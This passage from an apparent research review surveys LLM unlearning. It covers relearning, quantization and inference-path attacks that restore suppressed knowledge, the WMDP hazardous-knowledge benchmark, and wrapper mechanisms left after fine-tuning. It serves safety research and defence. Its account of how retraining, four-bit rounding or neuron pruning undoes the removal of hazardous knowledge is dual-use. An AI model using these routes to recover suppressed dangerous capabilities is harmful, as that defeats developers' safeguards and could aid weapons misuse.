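The first stage has to block A without affecting B or C, so later retraining on C should leave that block in place. The researchers tested this on WMDP with Zephyr 7B, an openly available model. After retraining on C, the model answered 43% of the questions in A correctly with ordinary RMU and 26% with layered RMU, about what guessing would give.

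The protection works in only one direction with RMU. Retraining on A instead brought accuracy on C to 50% with the layered method and 45% without it. The protection also depends on the form of the retraining material. Retraining on plain text about C, rather than multiple-choice questions, raised accuracy on A to 36% with layered RMU and 50% with ordinary RMU. Much of the knowledge in A was therefore still in the weights, even though it had seemed to be gone on the multiple-choice test. These results fit the idea of a shared inhibitor better than the claim that the knowledge was removed. Layered unlearning also takes a lot of compute, is sensitive to its settings, and gets harder with more parts, because the model has to distinguish every part from every other.

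*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds that the structure of the retraining sentences can matter more than their subject. Forgotten facts returned after training on sentences with the same structure about different people or things, but not after training on differently structured sentences about the same people or things. This fits the Paris and Madrid example, where unlearning one sentence weakened another with the same structure.

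### Unlearning that disturbs less and lasts longer

Sondej and Yang argue that facts return because unlearning damages general knowledge that many facts share. Retraining on other facts repairs this knowledge, which makes the forgotten facts available again. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded accuracy on hazardous questions at the point when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining never raised accuracy above that level. They think this explains Deeb and Roger's 2024 result, because that study allowed far more damage. The comparison is loose, because Deeb and Roger's 5% limit applied to accuracy rather than loss.

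Stopping older methods at 0.1% doesn't help, because by then they have barely reduced accuracy. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, finds activation patterns common across the forget set and removes them from each weight update, so the update is more specific to the individual facts. They combined it with a loss called MLP breaking, which makes the output of certain layers unlike their original output.

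In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the held-out test with these methods and one of their own, MCU, which excludes the common patterns from the unlearning loss itself. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the years of events. The last column is accuracy on a broad test of school and professional subjects.

| Method | Forgotten years, after unlearning | Same, after retraining on other years | General knowledge |
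|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The RMU row matches the 2024 finding. In the bottom row, retraining restores only 5 points and leaves the model near guessing, while general knowledge drops by 1.3 points. Deeb and Roger's result therefore reflected the methods of the time rather than a general limit on unlearning.

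Xiao and colleagues' theory gives a reason for caution, however. They divide the activations into independent directions and estimate how much of the change along direction *k* retraining reverses:

recovery<sub>*k*</sub> ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* *σ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup> *T<sub>r</sub>*)

*T<sub>r</sub>* is the number of retraining steps, *c* is a constant and *σ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the activations along that direction. Changes along high-variance directions reverse within a few steps, while changes along low-variance directions take much longer to reverse. The researchers also argue that even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably reconstruct the low-variance directions, but the formula alone predicts slow recovery, not the absence of recovery. They left jailbreaks for later work.

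*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) describes another method that held up under retraining and illustrates it with one invented birthday. Several older methods made the model get the birthday wrong, but retraining brought back the correct year. With the new method, the year stayed suppressed after retraining. A single example can't show how reliable the method is.

### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

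Many unlearning experiments use invented facts, which researchers must first teach the model by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared such facts with real ones in two models that handle images and text. The researchers paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then applied NPO with the same settings. Scores on the fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while scores on the pretrained facts declined much more slowly.

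Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the difference. A developer can remove fine-tuned facts without losing earlier knowledge by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning, though this is rarely practical because it also discards everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. No such earlier version exists for pretrained facts. They prove that if the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall by *γ*, the score on other knowledge falls by at least *μγ*<sup>2</sup>/(2*K*<sup>2</sup>) − *ε*<sub>0</sub>*γ*/*K*, where *K*, *μ* and *ε*<sub>0</sub> are constants. This lower bound is positive only under the proof's assumptions.

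In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) varied both the training stage and the popularity of the facts. From 57,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database, they derived 28,600 questions that have a single accepted answer and that Llama 3.1 8B already answered roughly correctly. They scored each fact's popularity by adding up the Wikipedia links for the two things it connects. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" scores 2,435, while "cowpunk is a kind of punk music" scores 47. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the facts.

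In the main experiment, the researchers made the model unlearn either the most popular or the least popular 5% of the facts about cities, 482 in each case. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the right answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts and model | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, pretrained only | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
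| Rare, also fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Popular, pretrained only | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Popular, also fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Borisiuk and colleagues found that unlearning raised the pretrained model's score for popular facts, but accuracy on these facts, as judged by a second language model, fell from 0.92 to about 0.80. The answers had probably moved closer to the expected wording while becoming less accurate. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that the unlearning acted as further training on familiar facts. Popular facts were still harder to suppress than rare ones, whose judged accuracy fell by about twice as much.

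The order reversed in the fine-tuned copy, where scores on popular facts fell the most. Some of this drop was general damage, since scores on facts the model was meant to keep also fell, from 0.99 to between 0.73 and 0.85.

Results for Google's Gemma 7B don't follow the same pattern, although the paper describes them as similar. With NPO, the pretrained Gemma's score fell from 0.70 to 0.43 on popular facts, but only from 0.52 to 0.47 on rare ones. The fine-tuned Gemma's score barely changed on popular facts and fell from 0.97 to 0.30 on rare ones. The researchers used the same learning rate for both models and found the fine-tuned Gemma especially sensitive to it, so some of the reversal may come from the learning rate.

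Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the unwanted facts before unlearning them, because this makes unlearning more stable. But the model already knew these facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning only rehearsed them. Fine-tuning may have added a new way of answering that was easier to unlearn, while the older knowledge stayed in the weights. They didn't run a relearning test that could settle this.

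### Frequent, reworded and bundled facts

Popularity on Wikipedia is only a rough guide to how often a model saw a fact. Krishnan and colleagues controlled the frequency by including one group's biographies ten times as often as another's in the training data for their GPT-2 models. They applied gradient ascent to questions about each group, and accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both. But when asked to continue biographies instead, the model scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group. As model size increased from 20 million to 210 million weights, unlearning suppressed the answers to questions more effectively and left more of the biographies intact.

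Frequency had a similar effect in OLMo 7B, whose pretraining text is public. Facts were harder to suppress when their two halves, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together more often in that text. When the model did stop stating these frequent facts, it could still judge almost as well as before whether a proposed answer was true.

How hard a fact is to unlearn depends on how the training data words it, as well as how often it is repeated. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, describing each fact in either one way or three. Facts with three descriptions were harder to unlearn. Rewording only the facts that the model was supposed to keep made unlearning easier, because those facts survived it better. Rewording every fact also helped, compared with rewording none, perhaps because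 varied descriptions help a model store facts in a more orderly way.

Facts that share a passage are particularly hard to separate. Wu and colleagues trained models on paragraphs that each contained several facts about a person, then tried to unlearn one or a few facts from each. They scored the trade-off on a scale where 0.5 means the wanted and unwanted facts disappear at the same rate. Most scores were close to 0.5, compared with about 0.6 or more when the model had learned each fact from a separate text. Unlearning whole paragraphs worked better, as did unlearning single facts when each had its own sentence. Removing a public figure's family details while keeping career details from the same biography is therefore one of the hardest kinds of unlearning. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so the effect could be larger or smaller for facts learned in pretraining.

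Frequency therefore generally makes pretrained facts harder to suppress, with Gemma as an exception. Its effect on how easily facts return is less certain, because none of these experiments retrained the models on some facts and tested them on others. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, a different kind of prompt brought out the facts from frequent biographies without any retraining. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that frequent facts return more easily, since the model recovered famous events but few of the invented birthdays. However, it had learned the events in pretraining and the birthdays in fine-tuning, which could explain the difference equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pretrain a model on independent facts repeated different numbers of times, suppress them all to the same level, and run the held-out-facts test on each group.

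## Is broad world knowledge harder to suppress than single facts?

For their relearning test, Deeb and Roger had to choose facts that nobody could infer from one another. Much of what a model knows is more connected. The plot of a novel or the biology of viruses appears in the training data in many different wordings, and a reader who has forgotten one fact can often work it out from related facts. A developer can still bring a model's score on a test of such knowledge close to guessing, but suppressing the knowledge across every wording and line of reasoning is much harder.

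### How a deleted fact can be worked out again

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. Suppose a model has learned three facts: Arthur is Ron's father, Arthur is Ginny's father, and Ron and Ginny are siblings. A developer makes the model unlearn the third, and it stops giving that fact when asked directly. But the model still knows the first two, which together imply the third.

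The developer also has to make the model unlearn one of the facts about Arthur to block this route. If the model has learned that Molly is the mother of both children, it still has a second route. Wang, Niu and colleagues treat such knowledge as a graph, in which people are points and facts are the links between them. They weight each link by the model's confidence in that fact, as a rough measure of what the model would lose by forgetting it. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route between two points.

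Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's father, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.70 that she is Ginny's mother. The smallest cut, measured by total confidence, removes both facts about Ginny, for a total of 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. Removing all four facts would bring the total to 3.35. Even the smallest cut has an unintended side effect, since the model can no longer identify Ginny's parents.

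A real model doesn't come with such a graph, so the researchers search for one. They ask the model for facts about one of the two people, then about everyone it mentions, and continue until they reach the other person. They also decode the model's intermediate activations to find names that don't appear in its answers. A second model discards routes that don't support the target fact, and the minimum cut then determines which of the remaining facts to unlearn.

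They tested the method on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using the 100 facts with the most supporting routes for each model. The table shows results for NPO with a retain term. A route scores 1 if the model now gets at least one of the route's facts wrong. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the route's weakest fact. The next column shows how often answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

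| Model and forget set | Facts unlearned | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Qwen, targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
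| Gemma, targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

The minimum cut breaks more routes than unlearning the targets alone and does far less damage than unlearning every supporting fact. But part of the advantage comes from training on more examples. When the researchers enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, the score rose from 0.555 to 0.716. Across the five unlearning methods they tried, the larger set accounts for a third to three quarters of the gain.

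The score also has a weakness, because it measures whether the model still answers questions about the supporting facts correctly rather than whether it can still work out the target. The new method trains the model to get some of those facts wrong, and a model that gets everything wrong would score 1. Gemma did score 1.000 after plain gradient ascent on all supporting facts, while its scores for nearby facts and for reasoning both fell to zero.

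The search also misses many routes. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of a graph the researchers built from the novels found 2,794. A developer working on a less well-documented subject would have no such graph to check against.

### The same claim in other words

A model can also keep a claim because the forget set covers only some of the ways to word it. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, using claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, divided them into two sets, applied unlearning to one set and tested the model on both. If unlearning had removed the claim itself, the model should have failed on both sets.

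The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning on the first set, with all the model's weights trainable.

| Model, claims and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science, gradient difference | 94.2 → 55.6 | 89.2 → 87.1 | 58.8 → 56.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, medicine, gradient difference | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
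| Llama 3 8B, medicine, gradient difference | 71.9 → 55.8 | 56.5 → 56.1 | 64.8 → 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine, NPO with retain term | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |

In the first three rows, the forgetting hardly extends to the other questions. In the last row it does, but the model also lost 17 points of general knowledge. Its 15.4% on the other questions is below chance, so it was probably avoiding the right answers or no longer answering in the required form.

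Paul and colleagues also report that unlearning can damage a model's grasp of how concepts relate while leaving its knowledge of the facts intact. Some of their questions give a statement and a possible reason, and the model has to judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the statement. After unlearning, models often judged both parts correctly but denied that the reason explained the statement. The researchers offer this as a qualitative observation and don't count how often it happened.

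The design of the questions may partly explain why the forgetting generalized so little. In the examples that Paul and colleagues publish, the first true/false question about a claim has the answer "True" and the second has the answer "False". Similarly, the right answer to the first assertion question is that the reason explains the statement, and to the second, that the reason is false. If all the first versions went into the first set, unlearning could have taught the model to avoid the words "True" and "explains", whatever the claim. The true/false results closely fit this explanation. After unlearning with gradient difference on the first set of computer science questions, OLMo got 68 of that set's 101 true/false questions wrong and none of the 101 in the other set. The true/false questions may therefore exaggerate how little the forgetting generalizes. The gap was smaller on four-option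 questions, where OLMo got 15% wrong in the first set and 7% in the second.

### Suppressing a whole subject

Developers who worry about biological weapons can't list every dangerous fact, and publishing such a list would itself be dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which they describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its four-option questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is close to or forms part of the hazardous material. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000 and left out anything they judged too sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), 1,273 of these are about biology.

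The forget set for biology contains research papers rather than the test questions, so a method has to suppress the subject from ordinary text about it. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, does this by disrupting the activations that such text produces:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and choose a layer at which to intervene.
2. Draw a random direction *u* and keep it fixed. In the version that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, each component is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and *u* has length 1. Multiply *u* by a constant *c*, which sets how far to push.
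3. Run the model on a forget text and measure how far the chosen layer's activations are from *cu*.
4. Run the model on a retain text and measure how far the activations are from those of the frozen copy.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, and repeat with new texts.

If *h*(*t*) is the activation at token *t* in the model under training and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the activation in the frozen copy, the training minimizes

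*L* = E<sub>forget</sub>[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖<sup>2</sup>] + *α* E<sub>retain</sub>[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)‖<sup>2</sup>]

The first term is the forget loss and the second is the retain loss, weighted by *α* as before. The forget loss doesn't refer to any particular fact or answer. It should affect any text that produces similar activations, which is why the method can cover a subject without a list of its contents.

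In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that pushing activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also find that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the layers to update and the strength of the push as separate settings that need tuning.

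Results depend heavily on the model. Atil and colleagues scored RMU on WMDP with a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards both forgetting and general knowledge. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 in Mistral 7B but stayed at 0.29 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.30 in Qwen2.5 7B.

The first version of the WMDP paper used a forerunner of RMU called CUT. It used the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" followed by a hazardous topic, where RMU uses a random direction. Li and colleagues used CUT to reduce Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while its accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In the larger Yi 34B, biology accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and general knowledge from 72.9% to 69.0%.

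The method kept college biology largely intact but removed much of the model's introductory virology. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so the training did not distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology texts to use as a retain set, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. Training on closely related texts risked reteaching the model the suppressed material.

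### What multiple-choice scores miss

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The second point is sound, but the first holds only for a model that never learned the material, not for one that has gone through unlearning. Dang and colleagues' analysis suggests that RMU lowers the score by making the model's output unreliable, which can happen while the knowledge remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger found that brief retraining then restores most of the lost score.

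The questions are also only a stand-in for the hazardous material. To check how well they represent it, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is good evidence that the suppression extends to more dangerous facts. But the private questions have the same format as the public ones, so they don't test whether the model could still write out a procedure, find the mistake in a failed experiment or answer a series of harmless-looking questions that together reveal the hazardous answer.

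### Rounding the weights can undo unlearning

Developers often compress a model before deploying it through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values (16 at four bits per weight). *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first reported that quantization can restore knowledge a model seemed to have forgotten. The researchers took models fine-tuned on news articles or the Harry Potter novels and applied unlearning methods that protect other knowledge. On average, the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantization and 83% after it.

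One test compared the unlearned model with a model that was never trained on the unwanted articles. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about these articles, and gradient ascent with a retain term reduced this to 28.9. Four-bit rounding then raised the score to 50.1. The model never trained on the articles scored only 36.0 after the same rounding, so the articles must have been the source of much of the recovered knowledge.

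Four-bit rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes each weight very little. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' illustration, the largest weight in a block is 200, so the four-bit values are 25 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, it rounds to 25 either way, and the change disappears. With eight bits, the values are about 1.6 apart, so the weight rounds to 29.7 before unlearning and 32.8 after. In the experiments, eight-bit rounding restored very little of the unlearned knowledge.

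Rounding does not erase every small change. A weight that moves from 37 to 38 crosses the boundary at 37.5, so its rounded value jumps from 25 to 50. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change one hundredth the size of the gap will carry about one weight in a hundred across. How much knowledge returns therefore depends on more than the average size of the changes. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that it also depends on how sensitive the forgetting is, because unlearning settles on weights where even a slight disturbance in any direction can bring the knowledge back. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on rounding.

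*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) extended the finding to WMDP. In the methods tested, typical weight changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring four-bit values. But the recovery was much smaller than in 2024. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and rounding raised it to 31.0%, restoring a tenth of the loss. Three of the six existing methods showed no recovery on these questions, although two of those had badly damaged the model. The paper's text mentions recoveries of 6 to 7 points, but none of its results for this model and subject exceeds 5. Rounding can undo unlearning, but the extent varies widely with the method and the model.

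Sadhu and colleagues also explain why developers can't simply make larger changes everywhere. If *n* weights change and the loss on retained material may rise by at most *ε*, the typical change can be no larger than

√(2*ε* / *nF*)

where *F* measures how sensitive that loss is to the weights. For all 8 billion weights, with *ε* = 0.02 and *F* = 1, the limit is about 0.000002, roughly 380 times smaller than the gap. To reach the gap within that limit, a developer could change only about 57,000 weights.

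The proposed remedy, MANSU, therefore concentrates the changes. It finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers and trains all their weights except those that matter most for retained material. It then enlarges any change smaller than the gap to match it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced biology accuracy to 43.0% before rounding and 39.0% after, while general-knowledge accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.3%.

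That is a better trade-off than gradient ascent, which cut general knowledge to 23.5%, but the model still scores 14 points above guessing. Qwen3 8B still scored 58.1% after rounding. The paper doesn't report how the original models score after rounding, so some of the further drop from 43.0% to 39.0% may come from compression itself. The enlargement step also matters less than the theory suggests, since accuracy didn't recover after rounding even without it. The guarantee that every change survives is weaker in practice, because four-bit values are unevenly spaced and the method only approximates the narrowest gap, and surviving compression is a much easier test than surviving retraining.

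Wang, Deng and colleagues instead simulate the rounding during unlearning. On the news articles, the model scored 28.3 on unwanted knowledge after four-bit rounding with their method, compared with 50.1 without the method. But a separate measure of how closely the model reproduced the articles' wording fell only from 25.0 to 21.1, so the method worked much better on answers to questions than on copied text.

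### Is breadth itself the cause?

Breadth alone doesn't explain why connected knowledge resists suppression. Li and colleagues reduced accuracy on a whole area of biology to close to guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by only 1.5 points. Deeb and Roger's retraining restored most of both a broad subject and separate facts, so the broad subject didn't clearly return more easily.

The evidence on redundancy is mixed. The Ron and Ginny example shows how a fact can survive through related facts, but Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that unlearning worked better when the training data described every fact in several ways. It is also unclear whether more supporting routes make a fact harder to suppress. When Wang, Niu and colleagues extended their method from the 50 facts with the most routes to the top 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. The added facts had fewer routes, so they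 should have been easier to suppress if the number of routes were decisive. However, the forget set was also larger, and the search may have missed more of the added facts' routes.

Frequency is hard to separate from redundancy, because facts that appear often usually appear in many wordings. Paul and colleagues found that when unlearning did carry over to the other questions, the claims tended to come from less cited papers. Claims from highly cited papers are repeated and rephrased more often, so we can't tell from citation counts whether frequency or redundancy matters.

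The explanation with the most direct support is that forget sets are incomplete. Adding examples to the forget set broke more routes to the suppressed knowledge, even when researchers hadn't chosen the examples for that purpose, and choosing supporting facts broke still more. Paul and colleagues' models mostly kept answering questions that the unlearning had left out. This explanation also fits the commonsense tasks that resisted training on random answers. A developer can collect papers on virology, but no forget set could cover all the text that teaches a model common sense, such as the fact that a paper napkin won't hold a door open.

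## Can procedures such as arithmetic be suppressed?

Procedures are convenient to study because a short program can write out every multiplication problem with factors up to 20, whereas nobody can collect all the text that teaches a model common sense. Researchers can generate a forget set that covers the whole skill, check every answer automatically, and train an oracle model without examples of the skill. In small models, a few weight updates are enough to hide a procedure, but it returns quickly, even after training that makes a model's outputs almost identical to an oracle's.

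### Hiding multiplication in ten updates

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights on English text and on the four basic operations, written as equations and as word problems. It solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. They then tried to suppress multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Ten updates with gradient difference cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.5% and left addition and subtraction at 81.5%. MaxEnt did about as well in ten updates, with 1.3% and 79.5%. It resembles training on random answers, since it pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. After up to 500 updates with RMU, the model still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems.

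Whether multiplication and division appeared to resist suppression depended on a small change in the learning rate. With gradient difference at a rate of 0.000007, the model still solved 83% of multiplication and division problems. At 0.000008, it solved 1.5%.

When Lee and colleagues retrained the suppressed models on multiplication and division, the skill came back much faster than an oracle learned it.

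### What fine-tuning does to a known procedure

It is hard to tell whether a mechanism has survived fine-tuning without knowing what the mechanism was. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by building models whose procedures they had chosen. For some models, they wrote a short program and used a tool called Tracr to translate it directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so they knew exactly how these models worked.

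They trained other models on strings of letters generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols into strings with fixed probabilities. These models had to learn their procedures from examples, as a language model does, but the researchers still controlled which tasks the examples covered and how often each task appeared.

In the counting task, a marker at the start of each string indicated which letter the model should count. In one version, the model counted a's in 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining and b's in the other 0.1%. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that each contained exactly one more b than a.

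A model asked to count the b's in a string with four a's and five b's can count them directly, or it can count the a's, as it already knows how to do, and add one. The researchers checked which method the model had learned by testing it on strings that didn't have exactly one more b than a's. On a string with four a's and nine b's, a model that uses the shortcut answers 5. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining did well only when the pattern was present, so they had learned the shortcut. They also soon stopped giving correct counts of the a's.

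If *f*(*x*) is the number of a's in string *x*, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* adds one. Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper. The old procedure *f* still runs, but the model no longer outputs its result. Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a linear readout from any of its layers gives the right result, regardless of the model's final answer.

They looked for the old procedure in three ways:

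- **Pruning.** They searched for the neurons (individual units of the network) whose deletion would most improve counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored this skill, and the newly learned task got worse.
- **Probing.** Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the activations inside most of the fine-tuned models. Accuracy dropped only when b's had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate for fine-tuning was the higher of the two they tried.
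- **Retraining.** They trained the models to count a's again. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates. Models that had rarely done so took about 3,000. For comparison, a model pretrained to count b's needed 4,500 updates to learn to count a's, and managed it only at the higher learning rate.

The pruning result is the most striking because deleting a few neurons can't teach a model anything, so any skill that appears afterwards must already have been in the rest of the network. The retraining result is more modest. Where the wrapper was clearest, the old skill came back in about two thirds of the time that a comparison model needed to learn it. But the comparison model could already count another letter, which gave it a head start over a model that had never been trained to count.

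Fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper, even in these experiments. The shortcut gave the models an easy way to reuse an old procedure. In the compiled Tracr model, the researchers could see which letters the network attended to, and it kept attending to the a's after most kinds of fine-tuning. The pattern changed when they used a higher learning rate and removed the shortcut from the data. The models also stopped counting a's correctly as a side effect of learning to count b's, not because the researchers were trying to suppress that ability.

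### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues tested deliberate suppression on models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models could write stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing or a bad ending. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists by filtering twists out of the data, either alone or with one of two further changes. They then retrained the models to write twists again and used GPT-3.5 to judge the results. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

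| Model | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomization | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Only filtering with randomization reduced twists to the level of a model never trained on them. Even after this treatment, the model relearned twists faster than the control. But nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% after 30 updates is four stories.

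The other measurements are more reliable. During retraining, the suppressed models' error on stories with twists fell steeply within 30 to 300 updates, to a level the control never reached. Probes also recovered nearly as much information about twists from the activations as before fine-tuning, at least at the lower learning rate. A plot twist is not a procedure the way counting is, so this experiment mainly shows that wrappers can form in models that write English.

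### Two networks with the same outputs

Perhaps these skills survived because the suppression training was imperfect. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving a model the best training signal that an output-based method could have. Methods such as gradient difference aim to make a model answer as if it had never seen the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues had an oracle that really had never seen it, so they could train a model to copy the oracle directly:

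1. Train a reference model on English and all four operations, and an oracle on English, addition and subtraction only.
2. Train the reference model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities, including on multiplication and division problems.
3. Give a second network, which starts from random weights, the same training.
4. Retrain both networks and the oracle on multiplication and division for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates. At each point, use the rate that recovers the most skill.

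In the copying stage, the training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's probabilities *p* and the copying network's probabilities *q*:

*D* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

The sum runs over every possible next token *y*. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it came close to zero for both networks.

When the researchers retrained the networks, the one that had started as the reference model learned multiplication and division much faster than the oracle, while the one that had started from random weights learned at almost the same speed as the oracle. A language experiment, in which a smaller model had learned English and Korean and the oracle only English, had the same result. In both experiments, the gap appeared at every learning rate.

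The two copying networks had the same design, teacher and training text, and they ended with nearly the same outputs. They started from different weights, and only one set had ever encoded multiplication. The network that started from that set still had most of what it needed to multiply, but no test of outputs on ordinary problems could have distinguished it from the other. Outputs that look correct therefore can't establish that a skill is gone.

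The comparison is slightly weakened by the former reference model having had about twice as much training as either of the others, with 1,000 steps of pretraining and up to 1,000 steps of copying. Longer training might help a network learn any new task faster. A control trained for just as long without multiplication would rule this out. But extra training in English is unlikely to teach a model much Korean, so surviving knowledge remains the best explanation.

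The network that started from random weights relearned slowly, which also suggests that training a fresh network on the outputs of a suppressed one could be a remedy.

### Is multiplication a procedure or a list of facts?

Small arithmetic models may memorize answers rather than learn to multiply. In Lee and colleagues' data, the factors ran from 1 to 20, so there were only 400 possible multiplication problems, and the division problems used the same numbers in reverse. With 500,000 training questions on these two operations, the model could have memorized the whole table. The test questions came from the same range, so we can't tell from its scores whether it did. Suppressing its multiplication may have been closer to suppressing 400 facts than to suppressing a procedure. The Korean experiment and the counting task avoid this problem, because a language can't be learned as a short table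 and the counting strings vary too much to memorize.

Carrying out a procedure requires both knowing the steps and being able to follow them. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the two separately in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made models unlearn 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network.

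The researchers first trained each model to refuse questions about the chosen algorithm. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second model rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The forget set contained only questions about the algorithm as a concept, while the retain set contained other questions on code and mathematics. Afterwards, they gave the trained model programming problems with a time limit that only an efficient method could meet. It could run its code and revise it after a failure. The table shows the average success rate over the 20 algorithms when the model received no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a description of every step.

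| Model | No hint | General hint | Every step described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

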